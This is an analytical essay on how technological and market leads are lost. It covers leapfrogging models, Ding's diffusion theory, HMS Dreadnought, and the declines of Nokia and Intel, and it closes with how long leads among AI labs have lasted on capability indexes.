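Manufacturing's share of the American workforce rises gradually from 3% to 20%, then jumps to 100% when American productivity passes Britain's. At that point the world needs 60% of all workers in manufacturing, or 1.2 times the workforce of one country. The more productive country employs its whole workforce in manufacturing and the other employs 20% of its own, so the two countries swap shares when America takes the lead. America's share of the world's manufactured output rises from one-sixth to five-sixths.

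The size of this jump depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that British and American goods are identical, so the smallest difference in cost moves every customer. If some buyers preferred one country's goods to the other's, jobs would move more gradually. The second is that the two countries have equal labor forces. If America had twice as many workers as Britain, manufacturing's share of the American workforce would jump from 40% to 90%. Real factories also take years to build, so no country should expect to lose four-fifths of its industry at once.

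Wages are a much better warning sign than jobs. The ratio of British to American wages drops from 1.5 to 1.43 as soon as Americans adopt the new technology, then falls smoothly below 1. Most of the harm to British workers also comes early. By the time America draws level, a British wage buys about 15% less than before the new technology arrived, because food has become more expensive relative to British labor. The sudden loss of manufacturing jobs then does no further harm in the model, since workers who move to farming earn the same as they would in a factory. In reality, people can't change occupation so easily, so the job losses would hurt them too.

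Once American productivity exceeds 15, America makes all the manufactured goods and Britain grows all the food. America then has higher wages and more experience, and Britain can overtake it in the same way when another technology arrives.

### How well the model fits history

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging. The leader must pay much higher wages, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one, and the new technology must eventually be much better. If experience with the old technology had let British workers start at 11 instead of 7 with the new one, British firms would have switched at once and kept their lead.

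The Netherlands is one example of a leading nation that was overtaken. In 1700, Dutch income per person was about 50% higher than Britain's. The Dutch led in shipping, banking and trade and had little interest in spinning cotton, which the poorer English took up. In 1776, Adam Smith still described the province of Holland as richer than England, with higher wages. By 1820, income per person was higher in the United Kingdom.

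America's rise fits the model less well. American income per person was below Britain's in 1870, but American workers were often better paid than British ones during the nineteenth century. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that expensive labor pushed American manufacturers toward machinery. If so, high wages encouraged the new technology, whereas in the model they discourage it.

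The model also depends on new technologies arriving from outside. *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa, 2014) shows that leadership can change hands repeatedly without that outside source. Each country does its own research and learns from the other's, and the follower has more to learn. If it learns efficiently enough, it passes the leader, and the old leader can later retake the lead. But if innovation is so unprofitable that only the leader does any, the follower never gets ahead, because copying can at most make it as innovative as the leader, much as in Gan's model. A period in Furukawa's model lasts around 20 years, so the model describes generations of technology rather than yearly product releases.

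Brezis and colleagues suggested in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States. Japanese income per person had risen from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979. Japan never overtook the United States, even though it dominated several of the most advanced industries of the time.

### Using a technology more widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Japan failed because it didn't use computers widely enough. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology furthest through its economy, whether or not it invented the technology. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses in many industries, keeps improving and works together with other inventions. Ding uses "diffusion" to mean this spread of use, not copying by rivals.

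Jeffrey Ding expects the benefits of a general-purpose technology to take decades and to appear across the economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that such a technology matters so much because nearly every sector could adopt it. He is arguing against the view that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, known as leading sectors, and collecting monopoly profits from them. On that view, the benefits come soon after the invention and are concentrated in those industries.

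A country can grow more from a small improvement across most of its economy than from a large one in a single industry. If a country doubles the output of an industry that makes up 5% of its economy, total output grows by 5%. If another country raises output by only 10% across four-fifths of its economy, its total grows by 8%, although the gains may be less visible.

In Ding's account, a technology can spread when there is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs. A few brilliant scientists can invent it but can't install it in thousands of workplaces. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), the thesis that preceded the book, compares this explanation with the leading-sector view in three historical cases.

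The first case is Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. British productivity and industrial output didn't surge until decades after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, according to *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book. Ding takes the delay as evidence that Britain succeeded by gradually mechanizing many industries rather than by dominating cotton early. He told The Wire China that the key technology was cheap iron, which made early machines possible. Britain also trained many mechanics, some at evening lectures. Brezis and colleagues cite cotton spinning as the opportunity the Dutch missed, so they and Ding disagree about what put Britain ahead.

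The second case, from 1870 to 1914, is meant to show that a country can lead in science and in a new industry without becoming the overall leader. Germany had outstanding chemists and dominated the chemical industry. But the United States replaced Britain as the most productive economy. It used machine tools and interchangeable parts across much of its manufacturing, and applied basic chemical processes in many industries.

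The two explanations differ most clearly on Japan's challenge in the 1980s. Japan led in consumer electronics, semiconductors and computer hardware, so on the leading-sector view it should have overtaken the United States. But American businesses used computers more widely, including in services, and could hire more software engineers and computer scientists. American productivity rose in the 1990s, while Japan stopped catching up.

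### Objections to Ding's argument

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate Ding's book with him. Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, regard Japan as strong support for his argument. Britain both dominated the cotton industry and used machinery widely, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Japan dominated important industries without using new technology widely across its economy.

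Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. He puts Japan's population at about a third of that of the United States. Ding puts it at about half, which is closer, since Japan had roughly 124 million people around 1990 and the United States had 249 million. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because its income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%.

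The 71% and 85% figures must use different prices. A country with half of America's population and 85% of its income per person would produce only about 43% as much. The 71% evidently reflects the high value of the yen in the mid-1990s, which made Japan's economy look larger in dollars. So Kang is right that Japan had little chance of matching America's total output. But Ding is mainly trying to explain productivity, and a small country can be very productive, so population doesn't explain why Japan stalled at 85%.

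Kang's other explanation, that Japan was complacent and unwilling to reform, is harder to dismiss. He calculates that its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. A country that avoids reform might adopt computers slowly and also grow slowly for other reasons, and Ding's comparison can't separate these effects.

Daniel Drezner objects that the theory mostly explains the past, because nobody knows in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to research that counts how many different classes of patent use words associated with a technology. Such counts could show that a technology has many uses, but not how much any of them will raise productivity. Drezner also notes that if the benefits take decades to appear, the causes of a change in leadership arise long before the change itself, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding answers that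 his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and he leaves it to politicians to act on the findings.

Wei and Solingen want Ding to say beforehand which kinds of training institutions will succeed, and he concedes that he hasn't. The institutions in his cases range from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but they all produced more engineers with the relevant skills. Without a more exact description, one could always say that a successful country had the right institutions. Ding's book also compares many countries statistically, but even a strong correlation would not show whether using computers made countries productive or productive countries could afford more computers.

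These objections weaken Ding's claim to have found the general cause of national leadership more than they weaken his criticism of the leading-sector view. Japan dominated important new industries without overtaking the United States, and any theory that treats such dominance as sufficient for national leadership has to explain why.

### AI adoption in the United States and China

Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern as earlier general-purpose technologies. He argues that the country that makes the next breakthrough will gain little lasting advantage unless its businesses also adopt AI widely over several decades. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to do this. China has been catching up in research spending, scientific papers and patents, but Ding gives more weight to its lag in software engineering, business adoption of technology and general use of information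 technology.

He therefore thinks American politicians worry too much about advanced inventions leaking to China. He argues that turning away Chinese students would do the United States more harm by reducing its supply of AI engineers.

Other evidence favors China. Its factories install far more industrial robots than American ones do, which suggests that Chinese manufacturers can adopt new machinery quickly, though not all robots use AI and most of the economy lies outside factories. Kang also cites an estimate from Ding's own book that 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from producing more with the same labor and capital. China has therefore already shown that it can put foreign technology to use.

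Sales of AI services are a poor measure of how much each country uses AI, because a factory running a free Chinese model adds nothing to the developer's revenue. In business surveys, a company whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot may count the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI. Victor Seow, a historian of technology and another reviewer, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption.

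Productivity would be a better test of which country is gaining more from AI, but it responds slowly. Ding puts China's total output at around 65% of America's and says China is even further behind in efficiency. Most of that difference predates modern AI, so it can't show which country is gaining more now. If Ding is right about the delay, statistics may not settle the question for many years.

AI may also spread differently from earlier technologies. Wei and Solingen ask whether it could drive its own spread by replacing workers. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't rewire a factory, an AI system can write some of the software a business needs to use it. The more of that work AI does, the less a shortage of engineers should hold a country back, which would weaken Ding's main reason for favoring the United States. Companies would still need compute to run the models, and China has much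 less of it than the United States.

### HMS Dreadnought

In the leapfrogging model, British manufacturers lose their lead because they keep using the old technology. Critics accused the Royal Navy of throwing away its lead by adopting new technology in 1906, when it introduced a battleship that made the rest of its fleet obsolete.

When HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906, about 14 months after work on its hull began, a typical battleship had four 12-inch guns, a mixture of smaller ones and a speed of 15 to 18 knots. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, eight of which could fire to the same side. Its turbine engines could sustain almost 21 knots without the breakdowns that older engines risked at full speed.

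Critics then and since have accused Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, of giving up Britain's large advantage in older battleships. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, they argue that Germany could never have matched all the ships Britain had built over the previous decades, but could now hope to compete by building only the new type.

The old ships would probably have lost much of their value anyway. In 1903, the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicized the idea of a battleship armed only with big guns, and the British knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning such ships. Japan began building the Satsuma in 1905. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, the ship's designers intended it to have twelve 12-inch guns, but a shortage of gun barrels left it with four, along with twelve 10-inch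 guns. The first American ships of the type weren't finished until early 1910.

Britain was thus in the position of Gilbert and Newbery's threatened monopolist, which should develop the new product itself if someone else is about to. This was a change from its earlier approach to new naval technology, which *Dreadnought* (2007), an article in *War in History*, describes as reactive. A leader with the most shipyards can often let others take the first risk and then outbuild them, but not if the new ship is so superior that even a few would be dangerous.

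HMS Dreadnought made Britain's existing battleships less valuable but did not reduce its ability to build new ones. Suppose a leader has 40 old ships and its rival has 20, and the leader can build four new ships a year to the rival's two. If the old ships became worthless, the leader's margin would shrink from 20 ships to none. After five years, the leader would again have twice as many ships as its rival, 20 to 10, but for several years its margin would be small enough for an accident or a burst of foreign spending to matter.

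Britain also had a head start, because Germany had no comparable ship in service until 1909. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and Germany had 17. These counts include battlecruisers, which had big guns but were faster and more thinly armored than battleships. Britain had 37 ships of these types at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and Germany had 21. 1914-1918-online concludes that Britain never lost its lead in battleships. The totals don't show how far ahead Britain would have been if no navy had built dreadnoughts, but that was hardly an option once other navies had planned their own.

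Historians disagree more about Fisher's aims. The American historian Arthur Marder saw the ship as central to preparing the navy for war with Germany. Jon Sumida later put more emphasis on money, since Britain could no longer afford enough modern ships of every kind to protect all its interests. The naval history website Navy General Board cites a January 1907 summary in which Fisher himself considered cost-effectiveness the ship's main advantage.

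Ross argues in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* that Fisher didn't want a fleet of dreadnoughts. Fisher thought torpedoes and submarines would soon make large ships too risky to operate near an enemy coast. He planned to protect Britain with submarines and small craft and to send fast battlecruisers around the world. The navy's 1905–06 budget included only one battleship but four large armored cruisers, one of which it later dropped. In Ross's view, Dreadnought was a demonstration of the technology, and the navy went on building battleships because it was attached to an outdated strategy. Ross thinks this held back naval thinking for another twenty years.

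If that is right, Britain's mistake was stopping too soon rather than making its old fleet obsolete. Fisher was right that submarines would become a serious danger, but his preferred large ship, the battlecruiser, was not clearly a better choice than the battleship, and three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland.

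## Why a lost lead shows late and then all at once

Rival navies could count each other's battleships, but a company mostly judges its position by its sales, which can hold up for years after its product stops being the best. A formula economists use to study consumer choice shows how most customers can then leave within a few years, even if the product falls behind at a steady rate.

### A model of customers' choices

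Two companies sell competing products. Let *x* stand for the leader's total advantage with a typical customer, including performance, price and the trouble of switching to the follower. Tastes vary, so a few people buy from the follower even when *x* is large. Under a common assumption about how tastes vary,

leader's market share = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

If *x* falls by 1 a year from 4 to −3, the leader's share falls from 98% to 95, 88, 73, 50, 27, 12 and 5%. The leader loses 10 percentage points in the first two years, then 76 in the next four. At first hardly any customers are close to changing their minds, so a small drop in *x* moves few of them. When the two products are about equally attractive, many customers are undecided, and the same drop moves many more.

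The follower's share gives an earlier warning. It more than doubles each year, from 2% to 5%, 12% and then 27%. The ratio of the leader's customers to the follower's falls by 63% every year, from about 55 to 1 at the start to 20 to 1 a year later. The natural logarithm of that ratio is *x*, so a plot of it would be a straight line sloping down from the first year.

The decline is more gradual when customers' tastes differ more. If tastes varied twice as widely, the leader's share would fall from 88% to 82, 73, 62, 50, 38, 27 and 18%, never by more than about 12 points in a year.

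### What delays the loss

Part of *x* comes from the trouble of switching products rather than from product quality. If that trouble adds 2 to *x*, a leader with *x* at 4 has a technical advantage of only 2. Two years later its product is no better than the follower's, but it still has 88% of the market. If switching were no trouble, it would have 50%.

Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) that such costs discourage customers from moving to a more efficient supplier and let the old supplier charge them more. When *x* is 4, a leader that raises its price enough to lower *x* by 1 loses 3 points of market share, while every customer who stays pays more. When *x* is 1, it would lose 23 points from the same increase. A leader's profits can therefore peak shortly before its customers start to leave, and the higher price makes them start leaving a year sooner.

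A good brand works much like a switching cost. If customers judge a product by what they heard two years ago, the leader's market share follows the same curve two years late. But a leader that improves its product must also wait two years for customers to notice.

Contracts can delay a leader's loss of market share and make it more sudden. If every customer signed a five-year contract at the start, the leader would keep 98% of the market until the contracts ran out, then drop to 27%.

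Even without contracts, people don't replace a phone or a machine every year. If a third of them buy a replacement each year, the follower wins half of the new buyers in year 4, while 75% of people still use the leader's product. A company that counts its users will think it is doing much better than one that counts its new customers.

A growing market can also keep the decline from showing in the leader's accounts. In the original example, if the whole market grew by 50% a year, the leader's sales would keep rising until year 4, when it would already have lost half the market.

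### What speeds it up

Some products become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use it too. Phones benefit similarly from complementary products, because developers write apps for the phones that most people own.

A network effect can look like a switching cost while the leader is ahead. In the table, the network effect adds 2 to the leader's advantage when everyone uses the leader's product and subtracts 2 when nobody does. Customers respond to the previous year's market shares. The last column has ordinary switching costs, but the leader cuts its research as it loses customers, so by the time it has lost half the market, its product is falling behind twice as fast.

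| Year | Technical advantage | No switching costs | Switching costs worth 2 | Network effect worth up to 2 | Switching costs and research cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 73% | 61% | 65% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 50% | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | −3 | 5% | 27% | 1% | 3% |

The technical advantage shown is the same for every column except the last, where it falls faster. In year 2, the three protected leaders all have 86% to 88% of the market, and nobody could tell from their shares which was about to collapse. Two years later, one still has half the market and another has a sixth.

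With a network effect worth up to 4, the leader could keep 90% of the market indefinitely even if its product were worse by 1. But if the gap grew to slightly more than 1.07, it would eventually lose nearly all its customers. It could win them back only with a product better by more than 1.07, because the network effect would by then favor its rival.

The economist W. Brian Arthur made this kind of feedback famous. His 1989 paper, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can tip the whole market toward one technology, even if it isn't the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not be enough to reverse the shift. Expectations can strengthen the effect, since people avoid a technology they think others will abandon.

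Arthur's theory mainly explains how market dominance arises, but the examples on the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page suggest that dominance need not last. They include Facebook overtaking Myspace and Google overtaking Yahoo and AltaVista. In a model with both switching costs and network effects, Suleymanova (2009) finds that rivals can share a market rather than one winning it, though a monopoly becomes almost inevitable if either force grows over time.

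Employees can also speed up a collapse by leaving. The best engineers can usually find another job most easily, so they may be the first to leave a company whose prospects look poor. The company then has fewer people who can fix the product, and its rivals may have hired some of those who left.

### Nokia

The Finnish company Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) gives yearly market shares and describes the phones that Nokia hoped would keep it ahead. The sales figures in the table cover the whole company, including network equipment.

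| Year | Nokia's important new phone | Nokia's share of smartphones | Apple's share | Nokia's total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | N95, its most profitable ever | 49% | 3% | €51 billion |
| 2008 | 5800, about 18 months late | 41% | 7% | €51 billion |
| 2009 | N97, a "total fiasco" to one top manager | 39% | 14% | €41 billion |
| 2010 | N8, delayed by about a year | 34% | 16% | €42 billion |

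Nokia's accounts showed little sign of a crisis at first. Nokia (2008) reported that operating profit rose 45% in 2007. Reported operating profit fell 38% in 2008, but only about 9% excluding unusual items. When sales dropped in 2009, Nokia blamed the world economy, which was reasonable during a recession. Sales recovered a little in 2010.

Nokia's top managers had known about the danger much earlier. One remembered learning in autumn 2005 that Apple's phone would use the operating system from its computers, which "made my hair stand on end". About a year before the iPhone's launch, Nokia had fairly good specifications of it, and Nokia's chief executive was pressing for touch screens at every executive group meeting.

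But the top managers didn't know how badly their own software was doing. Middle managers knew, but many were afraid to say so. Their progress reports always put phones a month or two from completion, even those that eventually came out one or two years late, so top managers saw no point in starting repairs that would take six months. Many middle managers also underestimated the iPhone, because they compared it with the phones Nokia was planning instead of those it was selling, and because they could see that Nokia's sales were good. Some top managers realized that something was seriously wrong only when the N97 failed in 2009.

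This account relies mostly on 76 interviews that began in late 2012, when everybody knew the outcome. Vuori and Huy asked about specific events and checked the answers against documents, some of them written between 2005 and 2007. They also sent their findings to 331 managers. Of the 37 who answered, 34 agreed, but people who disagreed may not have replied. Apple's employees were afraid of Steve Jobs too, so fear can't be the whole explanation. Vuori and Huy think Jobs was harder to mislead because he understood the technology.

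Nokia's *Interim report* (2011) shows that the company sold 28.3 million smartphones in the last quarter of 2010, 36% more than a year earlier. The market was growing so fast that Nokia could lose market share and still sell many more phones. But the gross margin on its phones, the percentage of sales left after production costs, had fallen from 34.3% to 29.2% over the same year, according to figures published by BGR.

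Two weeks after that report, Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian, its smartphone operating system, with Microsoft's Windows Phone, but it didn't show a Windows phone until October. SlashGear's *Nokia Windows Phone Deal Final; Q1 2011 Sees Sinking Smartphone Share* (2011) reports that Nokia sold 24.2 million smartphones in the first quarter of 2011, still 13% more than a year before. Over the next three quarters it averaged only about 18 million a quarter. Its smartphone business lost money for the year, and Nokia admitted that Symbian sales had fallen faster than it expected.

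Outsiders had noticed Nokia's decline but underestimated its speed. GSMA Intelligence's *Will Nokia stick or twist?* (2011), written just before the announcement, described Nokia's loss of market share as a trend that had lasted several years and surprised few people. In 2010, the investment research firm Morningstar thought Nokia's problems were affecting its financial results sooner than expected, but still forecast revenue growth of 3% a year for five years. Instead, Nokia reported that phone sales fell by 34% in 2012, to €15.7 billion. In early 2013, its quarterly smartphone sales were less than a third of the 2010 average, going by Nokia's *Interim Report* (2013).

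The model fits part of Nokia's decline. Among people who bought either a Nokia or an Apple smartphone, Nokia's share fell from 94% in 2007 to 85%, 74% and 68%, which is close to the standard curve for the first three years. Some of the early fall reflects the iPhone's arrival in more countries. Against all its rivals together, Nokia lost only 15 points in three years, although a company with half the market should lose share fastest. Its customers ranged from rich buyers of new gadgets to people in poor countries who wanted a cheap phone, so they were unlikely to leave at the same time.

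Nokia also triggered the sudden drop in 2011 by announcing that Symbian had no long-term future. This gave customers and developers a reason to leave before Nokia had anything new to sell them. One top manager had kept quiet about Symbian's weakness for years because he feared this reaction. Symbian would probably have collapsed anyway, but nobody can say how quickly.

Nokia's response then made recovery harder. It cut research spending on phones by 9% in 2011 and across the company by 14% in 2012. In 2013 it agreed to sell the phone business to Microsoft. The rest of the company survived and reported an operating profit of €519 million for 2013. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how Nokia became a maker of network equipment.

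RIM, the maker of BlackBerry, would still have looked like a winner in 2009. Its smartphone share had doubled from 10% in 2007 to 21%, even as Apple's grew. At first both companies were taking customers from older kinds of phone, so RIM's growth was weak evidence that people would choose a BlackBerry over an iPhone. RIM's share fell to 16% in 2010, and BlackBerry later almost disappeared from the market.

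### Intel

Intel announced its delays, unlike Nokia's managers, who hid theirs, yet its sales kept growing for years afterward. Intel had long led in making chips with ever smaller features. In 2015 it announced a delay to its next manufacturing process, which it called 10-nanometer, and it didn't mass-produce chips with it until 2019. By 2018 TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms to sell, was mass-producing chips with a comparable process. In July 2020 Intel announced that its following process was late too.

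Intel's revenue was about $55 billion in 2015 and rose to $79 billion in 2021, three years after TSMC had caught up. By 2024 it had fallen to $53 billion.

TSMC doesn't sell its own processors, so Intel could lose customers only after another company had designed a good chip for TSMC to make. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, needed time to design one and to win the trust of companies that run data centers. Demand was also growing strongly, first from data centers and then from people who bought computers to work at home during the pandemic. The end of that boom explains part of the fall after 2021, so the figures overstate how much Intel's manufacturing problems cost it in those years.

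Intel's recovery is equally hard to judge from revenue. Intel (2026) reported sales of $16.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, with data-center sales up 78%. Customers wanted more processors to run AI agents than Intel could make. The growth is weak evidence that Intel has caught up with TSMC, because a company can sell products that aren't the best during a shortage.

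Sales at Intel's manufacturing business rose 58% to $6.7 billion, but Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) notes that much of this was work for Intel itself. Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions from the company's total, so outside customers probably bought very little. Production costs are a better sign. Mynavi News' *米Intel決算、21％増収も10〜12月期見通し届かず PC低迷で時間外株価は一時21％安* (2026) reports that a larger share of usable chips and faster production lowered the cost of each wafer, and that the manufacturing business cut its quarterly operating loss from $2.3 billion to $1.9 billion.

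Profits and share prices don't reliably show who leads in technology either. EFE's *Intel pierde US$11.609 millones a septiembre pese a aumentar ingresos* (2026) reports that Intel lost $11.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, although it made a profit in the third quarter. Its shares cost more than $140 in late June and fell to $63 after the October results, according to *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026). The immediate cause was a poor sales forecast, partly due to expensive memory chips keeping people from buying computers, so the fall was not a measure of Intel's technology.

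### How typical these stories are

People write about Nokia because it collapsed. Suppose 100 leaders fall behind technically, and 20 collapse while the other 80 shrink slowly or recover. If half of the collapses become well-known but only a tenth of the other cases do, readers will hear about ten collapses and eight other outcomes. They will think that more than half of these leaders collapse, when only a fifth do.

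Vuori and Huy chose Nokia as an extreme case because strong emotions are easier to study there. That choice makes sense for studying how a collapse can happen, but one extreme case can't show how often collapses happen. Less dramatic cases are easy to forget. Xerox took almost eight years to lose half its share of the copier market, and Seagate recovered after missing the 3.5-inch disk drive. A history of Intel that stopped in 2024 would also have had a neater ending than one that continued to 2026.

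Hindsight also distorts how we see warnings. Managers receive many of them, and some are as wrong as Christensen's about the 1.8-inch disk drive. Anyone who searches Nokia's records for a memo about touch screens will find one, but to judge whether Nokia should have acted sooner, we would need to know how many equally alarming warnings turned out to be wrong.

Studies of large numbers of firms avoid some of these problems. A 2002 study of 6,772 American firms by Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli found that only about one in twenty performed much better than its industry for ten years or more. Their *Schumpeter's ghost* (2005) used two large samples of firms followed over many years and found that such advantages were getting harder to keep. The PNR's *Is Hypercompetition Making the Best of Times Shorter?* (2017) summarizes the result as covering many kinds of industry, with successful managers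 relying on a series of short advantages instead of a single long one.

The finding supports the idea of hypercompetition, which the management scholar Richard D'Aveni proposed in 1994. McNamara, Vaaler and Devers (2002) describe it as the view that markets are inherently unstable, so managers can't depend on their existing skills and resources. But Lindskov, Sund and Dreyer (2020) found that unusually high returns last about as long as they used to, that firms have become only slightly less likely to survive, and that market dynamism changed only in the 1980s. If Wiggins and Ruefli's trend came mostly from that decade, the two studies may disagree less than they seem to, and neither would justify assuming that leads keep getting shorter.

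Such studies measure how long superior performance lasts, not how quickly it declines. Two firms can have equally long runs at the top even if one's profits take five years to fall to the average and the other's take one. There is good evidence that most firms don't stay far ahead for long, but much weaker evidence that they usually fall suddenly.

### Which figures move first

Missed deadlines were the earliest measurable sign at both companies. Intel announced its first delay six years before its revenue peaked, and Nokia's 5800 was late more than two years before the company's smartphone sales began to fall. One late project means little, because complicated projects are often late. It is more worrying when a product stays two months from completion for a year, or when the next generation is late too. Comparing products on sale at the same time is also useful, and outsiders can do it.

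The loss shows next in the choices of new customers, especially those who can switch most easily. GSMA Intelligence's *Nokia refocuses for success* noted that Apple, Samsung and HTC were gaining in more expensive phones in 2009, while Nokia still relied on a ten-year-old operating system. A small rival's growth rate can be more informative than the leader's market share, provided the rival is taking the leader's customers and not just finding new ones.

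Overall market share is less precise than it looks. Comms Business' *Nokia updates mobile device market estimates to include fakes* reports that Nokia estimated its share of all mobile phones in 2009 at 38%, then at 34% after it changed how it measured the market. A manager could easily mistake such a revision for a real decline, or the reverse.

Nokia's margin on phones fell during 2010, about a year before the number of smartphones it sold fell. Margins can be an early sign of trouble when a company cuts prices to keep its customers, but not when it raises prices for customers who can't easily leave. Nokia's overall gross margin rose slightly in 2008, when the company was already losing smartphone buyers to Apple.

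## How long leads in AI have lasted

Anyone can test a released AI model, whereas outsiders had to judge Nokia's position from its margins and market share. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As scaling01 explains, Epoch assumes that a model's result on a test depends on the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and finds the values that best predict all the known results. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

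OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks.

These figures count each model as a separate competitor, so a lead ends even when OpenAI replaces its own best model. The table instead counts each company as one competitor, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026.

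| Took the lead | Company | Model | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
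| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | still ahead in mid-August |

Between GPT-4's release and June 2026, the leading company changed only nine times. OpenAI led for 86% of that period, and three of its later leads lasted six or seven months each. Individual models lead only briefly, partly because companies release them more often. The leading companies used to release a new model every 213 days on average and now release one every 51, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

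Some of these lead changes may not be real. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 162.5 to 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, but the 90% uncertainty range around each score is more than five points wide. In an earlier edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0. The scores shift when Epoch AI adds tests to the index, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven new ones in July.

GPT-4's lead shrank in stages over a year, though the change in rank was sudden. Among the models with scores, the best rival was 16 points behind in March 2023. Anthropic cut the gap to 7 points in July and 5 in August. It then stayed at 5 points for six months, until Claude 3 Opus took the lead by 0.3 points.

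OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted less than four months. In December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. DeepSeek cut the gap to 3 points with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic cut it to 1 point in February. Google took the lead at the end of March.

A second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, extends the record to late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first in January, with Anthropic and Google close behind, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The next month, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Anthropic's model had taken the lead but predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex would pull ahead in coding. The two models came out on the same day, and GPT-5.3 Codex was already ahead on Epoch's index.

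In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score, 53. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google had released Carbon on 10 November, a day after Fable 5.2 came out, so Carbon's lead must have lasted less than three weeks.

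The scores from different months don't form a continuous series. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in January, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, although no model had become worse.

### How far behind the followers are

All the companies in the table are American. To calculate the average lag of seven months for Chinese models, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day from 2023 to December 2025 and found the latest American leader that it matched to within one point. The longest lag, 14 months, dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

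The next table makes a similar comparison for later models, using the September 2026 scores. It gives two lags for each model on its release day, the time since the last American leader it had passed and the time since the first one it had not passed.

| Chinese model | Released | Points behind the leader | Months behind the last leader it passed | Months behind the first it had not passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
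| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

DeepSeek's R1, whose release shook Nvidia's share price, was one month or four months behind, depending on which American model it is compared with. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the American lead almost doubled in points but shrank by more than a month in time. American models were improving unusually fast, so a larger gap in points represented less time.

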